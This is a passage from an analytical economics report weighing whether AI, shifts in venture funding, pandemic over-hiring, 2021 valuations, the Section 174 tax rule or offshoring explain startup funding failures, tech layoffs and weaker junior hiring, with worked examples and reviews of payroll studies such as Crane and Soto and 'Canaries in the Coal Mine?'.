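A figure that high is implausible because much of the money did not come from venture funds. US venture funds raised $147.3 billion in 2025 and the first half of 2026, equal to a fifth of what startups received over that period. Funds also invest money they raised earlier, but much of the rest must have come from corporations, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds, whose growing role NVCA (2026) notes. A sovereign wealth fund that invests $5 billion in an AI lab would not otherwise lead a dental startup's Series B.

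Crowding out is more plausible in small early rounds, where a venture firm with time and money for ten investments a year has to choose between startups. J.P. Morgan describes one group of firms as investing exclusively in young companies built around AI. AI's share is also high in data that mostly excludes the largest companies. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the money its customers raised in the first quarter of 2026 went to AI companies. Those customers raised $30.4 billion in total, less than a sixth of what the five largest rounds raised that quarter, so those rounds can't be driving the result.

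All of this evidence is descriptive. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that money and engineers devoted to AI are unavailable for other uses, but that not every AI project necessarily displaces a better one. To estimate a causal effect, researchers would need something that pushed some venture firms toward AI for reasons unrelated to the other startups they were considering, much as Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used buyout fundraising to study hot markets. They could, for example, compare venture firms that happened to own shares in an AI lab before ChatGPT's release with similar firms that did not.

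### Easy-to-copy products and prices from 2021

If AI is destroying the value of startups' products, the damage should be worst for startups whose customers can get much the same thing from a general chatbot or a competitor with coding agents. Those customers should leave or demand lower prices before investors pull out. Companies developing drugs should be largely safe.

According to PitchBook, nearly all fields other than AI continued to stagnate in 2025, presumably including many whose products AI can't copy. This is evidence against AI making products obsolete as the main explanation for the whole market, though it could still be the right one for many software companies. PitchBook-NVCA observe that coding tools and ready-made AI models have made technology products cheaper to build. That makes a startup easier to launch but also easier to copy, so there should be many first rounds and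 fewer second ones. But a shift of investors' money toward AI would also leave other startups with fewer second rounds, so a drop in second rounds alone can't show which explanation is right.

AI startups face the same danger. Jasper, which sells AI writing software, raised $125 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion in October 2022. Six weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which did much of the same work for free, and within a year Jasper had laid off staff and lowered the value it put on its shares. Nisha Dua of the venture firm BBG Ventures, interviewed in the midyear report, says many investors still back what she calls the "commodity middle", which includes products that add little to the other companies' models they are built on.

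Startups that raised money in 2021 can struggle to match their old valuations, mostly because investors now pay a lower multiple of revenue. Suppose investors paid 50 times revenue that year for a startup with $4 million in revenue, valuing it at $200 million. If they now pay 10 times revenue, it needs $20 million in revenue to match the old price. At 40% growth a year, that takes almost five years, and few startups have enough cash to last that long.

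This explanation predicts trouble for companies that last raised money in the boom, whatever their product. Dina (2026), in *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half*, reports that existing shareholders in companies that last raised in 2021 sell their shares at a 59.1% discount. At that discount, the $200 million startup would be worth about $82 million. At the end of 2025, 41% of unicorns had last raised money in 2022 or earlier, according to PitchBook-NVCA.

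But companies that last raised in 2021 include profitable ones that don't need the money, as well as ones with bad products or products that AI has overtaken, so the discount measures more than an inflated starting price. Prices have also recovered. The median startup without AI that raised a Series B in the first half of 2026 was worth $134 million before the new money, compared with about $103 million for all startups in 2021. Investors will pay 2021 prices again for companies they want, so an old valuation better explains a failed round in 2023 than one in 2026.

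### Startups that need less money

Some startups may raise less because AI reduces how much money they need. The median seed round of $3 million pays ten people for eighteen months if each costs $200,000 a year. If AI tools let eight people do the same work, the money lasts twenty-two and a half months. Across thousands of startups, that would mean fewer rounds and longer gaps between them, which would look a lot like a funding shortage in the data.

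*Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review of research, cites a 2024 study by Heller and Asam of software startups after the release of GitHub Copilot, an early AI tool for programmers. Startups more exposed to the tool got their first funding 19% faster than less exposed ones and employed 20% fewer developers. Copilot became generally available in June 2022, three months after the Fed began to raise rates, so a funding squeeze could explain the smaller teams, but it would not easily explain the faster funding. Together, the results are decent evidence that AI reduces the number of programmers a new company needs, though they come from an early tool and are weak evidence about companies that already have fifty employees.

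Carta's compensation report for the second half of 2025 also finds that small teams are becoming more common. Since ChatGPT's release, hiring at startups has slowed, departures have fallen and headcount is no longer growing much. Carta credits AI with reshaping how founders build their teams, but that period began with the worst funding slump in years, and startups that can't raise money also keep their teams small.

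If startups need less money, investors have to compete to invest, so founders should get better terms, whereas terms should get worse if investors are holding back. Terms have improved, and Carta describes them as favoring founders. Even outside AI, the median company that raised in the first half of 2026 got a share price about 1.6 times that of its previous round. This supports the explanation that startups need less money, but only for those that found an investor, which were probably the strongest.

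Rick Zullo of the venture firm Equal Ventures, in the same interview as Dua, says that many unfashionable companies end up looking like "zombies" in venture portfolios even though they are growing and generating cash. Such a company may fail to raise a round without having to lay anyone off.

### Explaining one failed round

Suppose the dental scheduling startup tried to raise a Series B in spring 2025 and found no investor. It is hard to tell why from national totals. It would be better to compare the company with startups at the same stage that sold similar software and were looking for money in the same quarter, some with an AI product and some without.

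Databases list the rounds that happened, so the comparison has to start from companies that raised a Series A at about the same time, including those that later disappeared. Say there were ten with an AI product and ten without, and compare them with similar companies in 2019:

| Raised a Series B | 2019 | 2025, if the market shrank | 2025, if AI made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an AI product | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
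| Without one | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

If both groups did badly, the startup's lack of AI probably wasn't the problem. The trouble may even be confined to its own field. In the third quarter of 2026, the number of cybersecurity seed deals fell for the second quarter in a row while the wider US market was strong (Zorz, 2026, *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*). A cybersecurity founder who failed to raise a seed round that summer faced fewer seed deals in the field as well as competition from AI.

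If only the companies without AI did badly, their customers' behavior can help explain why. Cancellations and price cuts before a company began fundraising suggest that AI products had made its software less valuable. If customers were renewing and revenue was growing, investors' preference for AI is a more likely cause, especially if the firms that turned the company down backed AI companies at the same stage in the same quarter. Splitting the companies without AI by the date and price of their last round then shows whether only those with 2021 valuations failed.

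The companies with an AI product may also have had better founders or faster growth to begin with. The most revealing cases would be startups that failed to raise money, added a minor AI feature, and then succeeded. If their revenue and customers had barely changed in between, the AI label probably made the difference.

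## How funding losses, over-hiring and tax rules led to technology layoffs

A startup that can't raise its next round still has to pay its staff, whatever the investors' reasons were. Suppose a startup has $12 million in cash, spends $1.2 million a month and earns $0.2 million. It loses $1 million a month, so its cash will last 12 months. If the founders expect to need 18 months, they have to reduce the monthly loss to $0.67 million ($12 million / 18) by cutting $0.33 million from monthly spending. If salaries make up three-quarters of spending ($0.9 million) and nothing else can be cut, they have to cut payroll by 37%.

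Paying two months' severance to everyone who leaves raises the cut to 42% of the payroll. If founders wait six months for a better offer, they have $6 million left to cover the remaining 12 months and must cut 56%, even without severance. So startups have good reason to lay people off as soon as the funding market worsens, while they still have a year's cash in the bank.

This calculation does not involve AI, though AI may affect who is laid off. A founder who has to cut a third of the payroll might choose the support team because a chatbot can answer most customers. An outsider who saw the support staff leave just as the chatbot arrived might blame AI for the layoff, but without the chatbot the startup would have laid off about as many people from other teams.

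Researchers could measure how many jobs a loss of funding eliminates by comparing startups that happened to raise money just before the market fell in early 2022 with similar ones that were due to raise just after. Nobody seems to have published such an estimate, so most of the evidence on startups comes from counts of layoffs.

### What the layoff trackers show

Roger Lee, a startup founder, has run Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* since 2020 and asks readers to report anything missing. Fortune (2023) describes the tracker's figures as inexact because they come from media reports and company announcements. In the table, the number of companies for 2022 is from Fortune, the 2023 figures are from the recruitment company Index.dev (2026), and later figures are from NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026).

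| | People laid off | Companies | Average per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 165,000 | 1,172 | 141 |
| 2023 | more than 262,000 | more than 1,180 | 222 |
| 2024 | 152,922 | 551 | 278 |
| 2025 | 122,549 | 257 | 477 |

The yearly totals combine companies of every size and funding stage, so the number of companies that cut jobs is a better indicator of what happened at startups than the number of people laid off. Most of the roughly 1,000 companies that cut jobs in 2022 must have been small, because Amazon and Meta alone accounted for 21,000 of the layoffs. In July of that year, an economist told Bove (2022) that the layoffs were concentrated in technology, especially at small businesses and startups that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

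By 2025 the number of companies with layoffs recorded in the tracker had fallen by 78%. Some of the drop, though probably not most of it, may come from journalists losing interest in small layoffs, which the tracker would then miss. The fall also fits Carta's staffing data, which show both hiring and departures at startups slowing. Many of the weakest startups had already closed by then, and others had shrunk to a size they could afford.

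The remaining cuts are much larger. NerdWallet reports that roughly 98 companies laid off more than 92,000 people in the first months of 2026, an average of about 940 each.

Whether technology layoffs rose in 2026 depends on the tracker. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that layoffs had affected 196,000 workers by 23 October, 60% more than Layoffs.fyi counted in all of 2025. But RationalFX, a currency firm that also tracks layoffs, counted roughly 245,000 in 2025 (TechNode Global, 2026), which is almost exactly the same pace as 196,000 by late October. Comparisons between years are reliable only when both figures come from the same tracker. NerdWallet's figures do suggest a real increase, since its 2026 count of 92,000 is already three-quarters of the 2025 total.

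Layoffs.fyi keeps a separate count of AI layoffs. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes every layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether the purpose was to replace people, to pay for AI investment or to respond to AI's disruption of the market, so the total does not measure how many people AI has replaced.

### Did technology companies hire too many people?

A company has over-hired if it employs more people than it needs. Outsiders can't see how many it needs, so they compare its headcount with a baseline, usually an earlier level or trend.

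Layoffs are a poor measure of total technology employment, because other companies can hire the people who were laid off. In 2023, Apricitas' *What was the Tech-cession?* found that the layoffs had barely reduced total employment in technology industries. Employment had stopped growing but was still half a million higher than before the pandemic.

Growth rates estimated by Crane and Soto (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, show how much the choice of baseline matters. Their paper, *AI and Coder Employment*, defines coder-intensive industries as those in which more than a tenth of workers are programmers or have similar jobs. The first three columns below give their estimates of yearly employment growth, in percent. The last two are rough calculations from those rates, assuming three years since ChatGPT's release.

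| | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | Since ChatGPT | Total change since February 2020 | Gap from pre-pandemic trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private employers | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | +4% | −5% |
| Information sector | 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.8 | −2% | −8% |
| Coder-intensive industries | 3.8 | 4.7 | −1.0 | +10% | −11% |
| Software publishers | 8.8 | 10.4 | 0.1 | +30% | −19% |

Software publishers employ 30% more people than in February 2020, but 19% fewer than if they had kept growing at their old rate. Measured against that trend, there is a large shortfall to explain, but someone who compares employment with its 2020 level might conclude that the industry still has jobs to cut.

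Technology companies did little over-hiring if their earlier hiring trend is the right standard. Between February 2020 and October 2022, coder-intensive industries added only about 2% more jobs than they would have at their earlier pace, and software publishers about 4% more. Correcting an excess of that size could not explain three years without growth. But the earlier pace may have depended on low interest rates, and no industry can grow by 9% a year forever. Technology's share of US employment hardly changed for most of the 2000s.

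Crane and Soto use a more careful baseline, testing how well each industry's growth from 2016 to 2019 predicts its growth from 2020 to July 2025. Industries that grew fast before the pandemic generally kept growing fast afterwards, but less so. Coder-intensive industries as a group grew exactly as much as this relationship predicts. By this standard, the weak years after 2022 only offset the hiring boom, leaving no shortfall for AI to explain by mid-2025. Crane and Soto add that a shortfall will appear if growth remains sluggish.

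Employment across an industry can be on trend even when particular companies, such as Meta, have over-hired heavily. A startup that hired ahead of a Series B it never raised also had too many people.

Job advertisements show a larger boom than employment figures do, because they measure the jobs employers want to fill rather than the people they employ. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?*, software was the only field in which advertisements on the jobs site Indeed more than doubled at the 2022 peak. Software advertisements then fell faster than those in any other field. In July 2025, technology postings were 36% below their early 2020 level, according to *Laying off workers because of AI is more of a fashionable excuse* (O'Brien, 2025). They were down roughly two-thirds from their 2022 peak.

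### Are 1.5 million or 3 million jobs missing?

The choice of baseline also affects a widely quoted estimate of missing white-collar jobs. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

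Earlier in the year, *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, estimated a shortfall twice as large. It extends the trend from 2015 to 2019, when employment in finance, information and professional and business services grew by 1.9% a year. By February 2026, these industries had about 3 million fewer jobs, or 8%, than if that trend had continued.

Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that the same sectors gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since. The difference of 68,000 a month adds up to 2.5 million jobs over the 37 months to May 2026.

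| Baseline | White-collar jobs missing |
|---|---|
| Level in April 2023 | 0.7 million |
| Growth path of 2005–19 | 1.5 million |
| Average monthly gain in the decade to April 2023 | 2.5 million |
| Growth trend of 2015–19 | 3 million |

These figures don't cover exactly the same jobs or months, but most of the variation comes from the baseline. The 2005–19 path includes the deep recession of 2008–09, which lowers it. From 2015 to 2019, the economy expanded without interruption and employers could still hire people without jobs. With Levanon's figures, lowering the assumed growth rate from 1.9% a year to 1.2% halves the shortfall, and at about 0.5% it disappears.

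Levanon makes a good case that the shortfall in white-collar employment isn't just a correction of over-hiring in technology. The information sector, which is the closest to technology, accounts for less than a tenth of it. White-collar employment only returned to its old trend in late 2022, so by that measure there was no surplus to correct. He also points out that output in these sectors kept growing while employment stalled, whereas a simple collapse in demand would have reduced both.

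Levanon goes too far in treating the widening gap between employment and its projected trend as a sign of AI. If growth slows permanently for any reason, that gap widens every year. Higher interest rates could widen it for several years, and a workforce that grows more slowly could widen it indefinitely. Levanon also finds that information, finance and professional services are all about 8% below trend. Because these sectors do different work, AI should have hurt some more than others, so the similar shortfalls fit a common cause at least as well as they fit AI. The professional and business services sector, which makes up two-thirds of the total shortfall he finds, includes temp agencies, security guards and landscapers.

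The November report is more cautious. Irwin and Brown write that its researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The researchers also find one pattern that fits AI better than those causes. In industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job postings for entry-level work was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while in the wider economy it hardly changed.

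Even a perfect baseline would show little about layoffs, because employers never created most of the missing jobs. According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place."

### When a company with no profit owes tax

From 2022, Section 174 of the US tax code required companies to spread deductions for research spending over five years, or fifteen for work abroad. The rule treated the spending as if it began halfway through the year, so companies could deduct only a tenth of the domestic cost in the first year.

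Suppose a software company had $5 million in revenue, paid American programmers $4 million and spent $1 million on everything else. It made no profit, so before 2022 it would have owed no tax. Under the new rule, it could deduct the $1 million but only $0.4 million of the programmers' pay, leaving a taxable profit of $3.6 million. At the 21% corporate rate, it owed $756,000, almost enough to pay four programmers $200,000 each. Losses from earlier years could offset up to 80% of the taxable profit, reducing the bill to as little as about $151,000.

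The effect on a company's taxes also shrinks with time. In the second year, the company deducts a tenth of that year's pay and a fifth of the previous year's, which together equal 30% of a year's pay if its spending is steady. By the sixth year, it deducts the equivalent of a full year's pay. The rule should therefore have hurt companies most in 2022 and 2023, and growing companies more than stable ones.

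The startup with 12 months of runway would not have owed any tax. It earns $2.4 million a year and spends $3.6 million on costs other than salaries, so it would have a tax loss even if every employee were a programmer and it could deduct almost none of their pay. The rule was a serious problem for small software companies near break-even and for large profitable ones, but much less so for the typical startup that relies on investors' money.

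The timing also weakens the tax explanation. Technology layoffs surged in May 2022, but most companies did not file their first full tax returns under the rule until the spring of 2023. Some firms had to make estimated payments before filing, and others could anticipate the tax they would owe, but many expected Congress to repeal the rule before it affected them.

Research on Section 174 doesn't show that the tax rule caused mass technology layoffs. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer asked in January 2024 whether American companies would hire fewer engineers because of the rule, and by June 2025 the news site Quartz was calling it a hidden time bomb behind the layoffs. Crane and Soto cite two studies from 2025, neither of which estimates jobs lost. Cowx and colleagues find that the rule reduced research spending. Du and Li, who use a broader sample of firms over a longer period, find no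 fall in companies' internal research and an increase in the research they paid others to do.

In July 2025, Congress reversed the domestic part of the rule and let small companies claim the deductions they had missed from 2022 to 2024. If the rule had been holding back a lot of hiring, demand for programmers should have recovered soon afterwards. In March 2026, Crane and Soto described software job postings as mostly flat since 2024, with a slight recent rise. This is at most weak support for the tax explanation, because the Fed had also cut interest rates in late 2025.

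### Programmers abroad

Congress kept the rule that companies must deduct foreign research costs over fifteen years. A company that spends $1 million on programmers in the United States can now deduct all of it in the first year, but if it spends the same amount in India, it can deduct only about $33,000. A profitable company therefore saves roughly $200,000 in first-year tax by spending the money in the United States, so the tax code now discourages offshoring more than it did in 2023. But a company still saves money by hiring a foreign programmer who costs a third as much, and a startup with no taxable profit can ignore the tax difference.

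There is little good evidence on how many American technology jobs have moved abroad since 2020. O'Brien reports that Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian outsourcing company, announced 12,000 layoffs in 2025, about 2% of its workforce. The company would probably not have cut staff if American firms had been sending it much more work. But many American firms now employ people in India directly, and Tata's cuts may partly reflect AI, which the company mentioned when announcing them.

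### Programmers' jobs since ChatGPT

Programming is one of the main uses of AI, so Crane and Soto argue that any reduction in employment from AI should appear early among programmers. They use the monthly household survey from January 2015 to January 2026 and a Labor Department database that rates how important programming is to each occupation. The occupations they call "coders", of which software developers are the largest, make up about 3.7% of employment.

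Before ChatGPT, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year. Since then it has grown 3.9 percentage points more slowly, so it is still rising by about 1% a year. The slowdown could simply mean that coders work in industries that have struggled since 2022. To check, Crane and Soto calculate how fast coder employment would have grown if each industry had expanded or cut its coders in line with the rest of its staff:

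expected growth = Σᵢ (industry *i*'s share of all coders × growth of other jobs in industry *i*)

If 60% of coders work in an industry that grows by 2% and 40% in one that shrinks by 1%, coder employment should grow by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8%. If it actually falls by 2.2%, something specific to coders has lowered it by 3 percentage points.

The results, in percentage points a year, separate the slowdown into a part that coders shared with their colleagues and a part that they did not:

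| | Slowdown in coder jobs | Shared with the rest of the industry | Specific to coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 3.9 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Coder-intensive industries | 6.2 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Other industries | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |

In coder-intensive industries, about 43% of the slowdown in coder job growth was shared with other jobs. This part would include the effects of high interest rates, lost funding and general over-hiring, as long as companies cut all their staff at the same rate. Outside these industries, other jobs grew faster than before, but coders still fell behind.

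A slowdown of 3 points a year over three years comes to about 500,000 jobs. Crane and Soto warn against concluding that AI eliminated that many, because many of the people affected would have found other work and AI may also create demand for labor elsewhere. They see no break in coders' average wages in 2022.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI caused the part of the slowdown specific to coders. Crane and Soto repeat the test on the fifth of workers least exposed to AI and find no significant slowdown over the full period. The gap between actual and expected coder employment widened mainly from the middle of 2024, when AI tools were much better. But a statistical test for sudden changes in the trend, run without specifying dates in advance, finds one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto think the test fails to separate the end of the pandemic from the arrival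 of AI. They may be right, since the survey is noisy and the test also finds an unexplained break in 2017. However, technology companies had also just begun to lay people off in large numbers in June 2022.

Like firm-time effects, the method can't distinguish AI from anything else that hurts coders more than their colleagues, such as the tax rule, offshoring or a decision to stop developing new products. Two findings make AI more plausible. The result is similar outside coder-intensive industries, where few startups operate and the tax rule probably mattered less. It also holds when computer systems design is excluded, and that industry includes most contract programming, which is probably among the easiest work to send abroad.

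The estimate also depends on who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto make the group a quarter smaller or larger, nearly all the estimates still point to a slowdown, but about half are no longer statistically significant. Few of these coders work at startups. About 40% are in computer systems design, where many work for software and IT contractors. The study provides decent evidence that something other than a general technology slump, probably including AI, has reduced demand for programmers, but it doesn't explain any particular startup's layoffs.

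### Layoffs before and after useful AI tools

Technology companies laid off roughly 427,000 people in 2022 and 2023, about 39% of them in 2022, according to Layoffs.fyi. Fewer than 10,000 of those layoffs came in the first quarter of 2022, and the numbers surged from May. Three weeks before ChatGPT's release, Marketplace's *What Silicon Valley’s boom-and-bust history tells us about its latest slowdown* (2022) reported thousands of job cuts at Twitter, Lyft, Stripe, Salesforce and Meta. GitHub Copilot had been on general sale since June, but it would not have led companies to lay off recruiters.

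Layoffs peaked in January 2023, when ChatGPT was a few weeks old and companies had not had time to replace anyone with it. AI could still have contributed in other ways. For example, Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs that month, five days before its investment in OpenAI. Over the rest of 2023, managers' expectations of AI may have led to some cuts, but the tools could do little of most people's work. So AI can't explain the 2022 layoffs, and it probably contributed only a little to those of 2023.

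The causes that explain those years explain the large layoffs of 2025 and 2026 less well. If a company had 30% too many people at the end of 2021 and 10% of its staff left each year, it could eliminate the surplus in two and a half years without layoffs by not replacing them. Over-hiring in 2021 is therefore a weak explanation for a cut in 2026, except at companies such as Block, which kept growing through 2023. The largest companies are not short of cash either. Microsoft laid off about 15,000 people in the first seven months of 2025 while its profits soared, according to O'Brien.

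AI is a better explanation for these cuts, but often because it is expensive. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) reports that Meta decided to lay off 8,000 people to offset its AI investments, and might move another 7,000 into AI-related jobs. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026), from a venture capital firm, finds that the expected collapse in coding jobs has not happened, although hiring across technology companies is at only 75% of its pre-pandemic level. Engineering has held up better than most other kinds of work, which would be surprising if AI had mainly been replacing programmers. These findings are hard to reconcile with Crane and Soto's results, although SignalFire looks at recent hiring by technology companies, while Crane and Soto look at everyone who programs for a living.

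Less has changed since 2022 for small startups without an AI product. Interest rates are still far above their 2021 level, investors still put much less into these companies than they did that year, and cutting a third of the payroll still makes a startup's cash last about six months longer. If such a startup lays people off in 2026, lack of money is a more likely reason than AI doing their work, although AI may be part of the reason investors put their money elsewhere.

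## Payroll studies of jobs more and less exposed to AI

Layoff counts miss the junior jobs that employers leave unfilled. Payroll records can reveal this fall in hiring because they list each employer's workers every month. The best-known study of such records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The title refers to the canaries that warned miners of gas, because young office workers may be the first affected if AI harms job prospects.

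### Who is in the payroll data

The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. Brynjolfsson and colleagues keep only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. In this balanced panel, employment doesn't appear to rise or fall just because ADP gained or lost a customer. A smaller panel goes back to January 2018, so it includes two years before the pandemic. Both cover only full-time employees under 70.

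ADP sorts more than 7,000 job titles into occupations. The researchers rank these occupations by the exposure score from *GPTs are GPTs* and divide them into fifths. The least exposed fifth includes warehouse laborers and cleaners, the middle fifth includes nurses and truck drivers, and the most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants and software developers.

About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers fill many of these gaps with the title the same person had in another month. They say this doesn't drive their findings, and the pattern is the same without it, but the decline is smaller. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 with the gaps filled, and by 8% without.

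### How the 19% gap is calculated

Across all ages, employment in the panel rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These records therefore show no mass displacement.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The study's main figure compares the two groups:

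shortfall = 1 − (0.89 / 1.10) = 0.19

Suppose 1,000 young people worked in exposed jobs in November 2022 and 890 did in June 2026. If their number had grown as fast as in less exposed jobs, it would have reached 1,100, so the shortfall is 210, or 19% of 1,100. Only 110 of those 210 are jobs that existed and disappeared. The other 100 are jobs that were never added, and some of the 210 people may be working in less exposed jobs instead.

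Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of 35- to 49-year-olds grew by about 10% in the two fifths of jobs most exposed to AI, similar to the growth in less exposed jobs.

The study's headline number has changed with each version, partly because the researchers changed how they measure the gap:

| Version | Data up to | Headline gap | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Regression with firm-time effects |
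| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Regression with firm-time effects |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | The simple calculation above |

The gap grew by four points under the simple calculation, from 15% in July 2025 to 19%. The 13% figure came from a different method and is not comparable. The researchers now prefer the simple calculation because it needs no modeling choices, but it does not control for factors other than AI that might have hurt exposed jobs.

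### Which explanations survive the tests

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate the percentage change in young employment in each of about 600 occupations and run a regression:

changeₒ = α + Σ β_q × (1 if occupation *o* is in fifth *q*) + controlsₒ + εₒ

Each β_q compares one fifth with the least exposed fifth, and occupations with more workers get more weight. The controls are characteristics of the occupation, such as its sensitivity to interest rates. If such a characteristic explains the decline, adding it should move β for the most exposed fifth toward zero.

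The table gives that coefficient for ages 22–25. A value of −0.179 means employment growth was 17.9 percentage points lower than in the least exposed fifth. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Controls | Panel since 2018 | 95% range | Panel since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.179 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.193 |
| Interest-rate sensitivity | −0.178 | −0.26 to −0.10 | −0.174 |
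| Remote work in job postings | −0.152 | −0.24 to −0.06 | −0.185 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −0.091 | −0.19 to +0.01 | −0.059 |
| All three | −0.080 | −0.19 to +0.03 | −0.051 |

Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity makes almost no difference to the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though the sensitivity measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and may understate how much the 2022 increases affected office work. Remote work explains little of the gap, but controlling for education cuts it in half.

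With all the controls, the remaining gap is no longer statistically significant, but it may not be zero. The range runs from slightly positive to −0.19, which includes the original estimate. Education and AI exposure overlap so much that they are hard to separate in the regression. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% of workers with a degree.

Whether to control for education depends on why occupations with many graduates did badly. If students learned less during the pandemic, and employers became reluctant to hire new graduates as a result, education would be a confounder, a separate cause affecting the same occupations, and −0.091 would be the better estimate. But AI may be especially good at what people learn in college, such as accounting rules or programming languages. A high share of graduates would then be part of what makes an occupation easy to automate,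 so controlling for it would remove part of AI's effect, and −0.179 would be the better estimate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two numbers as the ends of a range, which seems right.

They also split the occupations by education. Where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed. Poorly prepared graduates can't explain that difference, because few workers in these jobs have degrees. Where more than 70% have degrees, employment fell overall and exposure made less difference. So the evidence that education alone doesn't explain the declines comes from jobs like receptionist and bank teller, and it is weaker for the graduate jobs that get most of the press coverage.

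The slump in technology doesn't explain the gap either. In the panel since 2021, the coefficient is −0.193 for all occupations, −0.190 without computer occupations and −0.166 without technology firms. These results also count against the tax change on research spending as a general explanation.

Controlling for an occupation's characteristics cannot show when the decline began. Jobs more exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already declining before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that a hiring freeze, followed by the ordinary ageing of workers, could produce much of the later gap.

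### Automation and assistance

If AI is responsible, employment should fall most in occupations where people use it to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test this with the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts conversations with the chatbot Claude by occupation and by type of use. A conversation counts as automation if the person hands over a whole task, such as formatting a document, and as assistance if they ask for an explanation or work with Claude to improve a draft.

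One regression includes three measures of AI use: automation, assistance and total use. For 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The other two coefficients are small and not statistically significant. The automation coefficient shrinks with age, to under 1 point for workers over 40. For those older workers, employment grew slightly faster in occupations that scored higher on assistance.

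Of the study's results, this one best fits an AI explanation. But the index covers users of only one chatbot, and its data begin in early 2025, when the gap was already large. People may automate tasks most in routine office jobs, which employers might have been cutting or moving abroad anyway. That explanation would also have to account for why older workers in the same jobs were largely unaffected.

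The decline among the most exposed young workers is also steepest in the states that use Claude most relative to their workforce, at about 19%. By region, it is about 21% in the West and 7% in the South. AI could explain this, but so could the venture capital slump, since the West has a large share of the country's startups. The result that excludes technology firms makes it less likely that the slump explains the whole pattern.

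### Fewer people hired

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure hiring by dividing the number of people who joined a firm over twelve months by the number employed at the start. They measure separations the same way, using the number who left.

Separations have fallen since 2022 in both the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI and the fifth least exposed. Among young workers, they fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs. Hiring rates in the two groups diverged after 2022, so the 19% gap is due to reduced hiring rather than more separations. The gap is therefore poor evidence about layoffs, at startups or elsewhere.

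Pay has hardly changed, and base pay for young new hires shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI. Starting salaries would be expected to fall if employers wanted fewer junior staff, but employers may be slow to change them. The payroll records also leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay at many technology companies.

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), by an economist at the Census Bureau, finds a similar pattern in government records that link workers to employers. It compares industries within each state instead of occupations. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker estimates that changes in interest rates may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline. These records are a valuable check because they don't depend on which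 employers buy payroll services from ADP. But industry is a crude measure of a job's exposure, because a bank's cleaners and analysts get the same score.

### The estimates within firms have become less reliable

The first two versions of *Canaries* relied on firm-time effects to compare workers within the same firm. For the 2026 version, the researchers improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and began to fill in missing titles. The simple comparison barely changed. The estimates within firms changed a good deal:

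| Change for ages 22–25, in log points | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 version | −11.7 | −10.5 |
| Data to June 2026, same rules for including firms | −5.3 (not significant) | −12.8 |
| Data to June 2026, looser rules | −6.8 | −11.3 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge in their summary of the revision that these estimates have become more sensitive to such choices, and that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

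In the new numbers, the second most exposed fifth now does worse than the most exposed, which isn't what one would expect if AI were replacing people. In the most exposed fifth, the gap within firms is only about a third of the 19-point gap without any controls. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gap arises because employers with many exposed jobs cut back on young staff of all kinds. High interest rates, over-hiring, lost funding or competition from AI products could each have caused that.

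### What other data show

The ADP sample overrepresents occupations exposed to AI, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare it with the American Community Survey, a large yearly government survey. The table shows the percentage-point difference in employment growth from 2022 to 2024 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for full-time workers aged 22–25.

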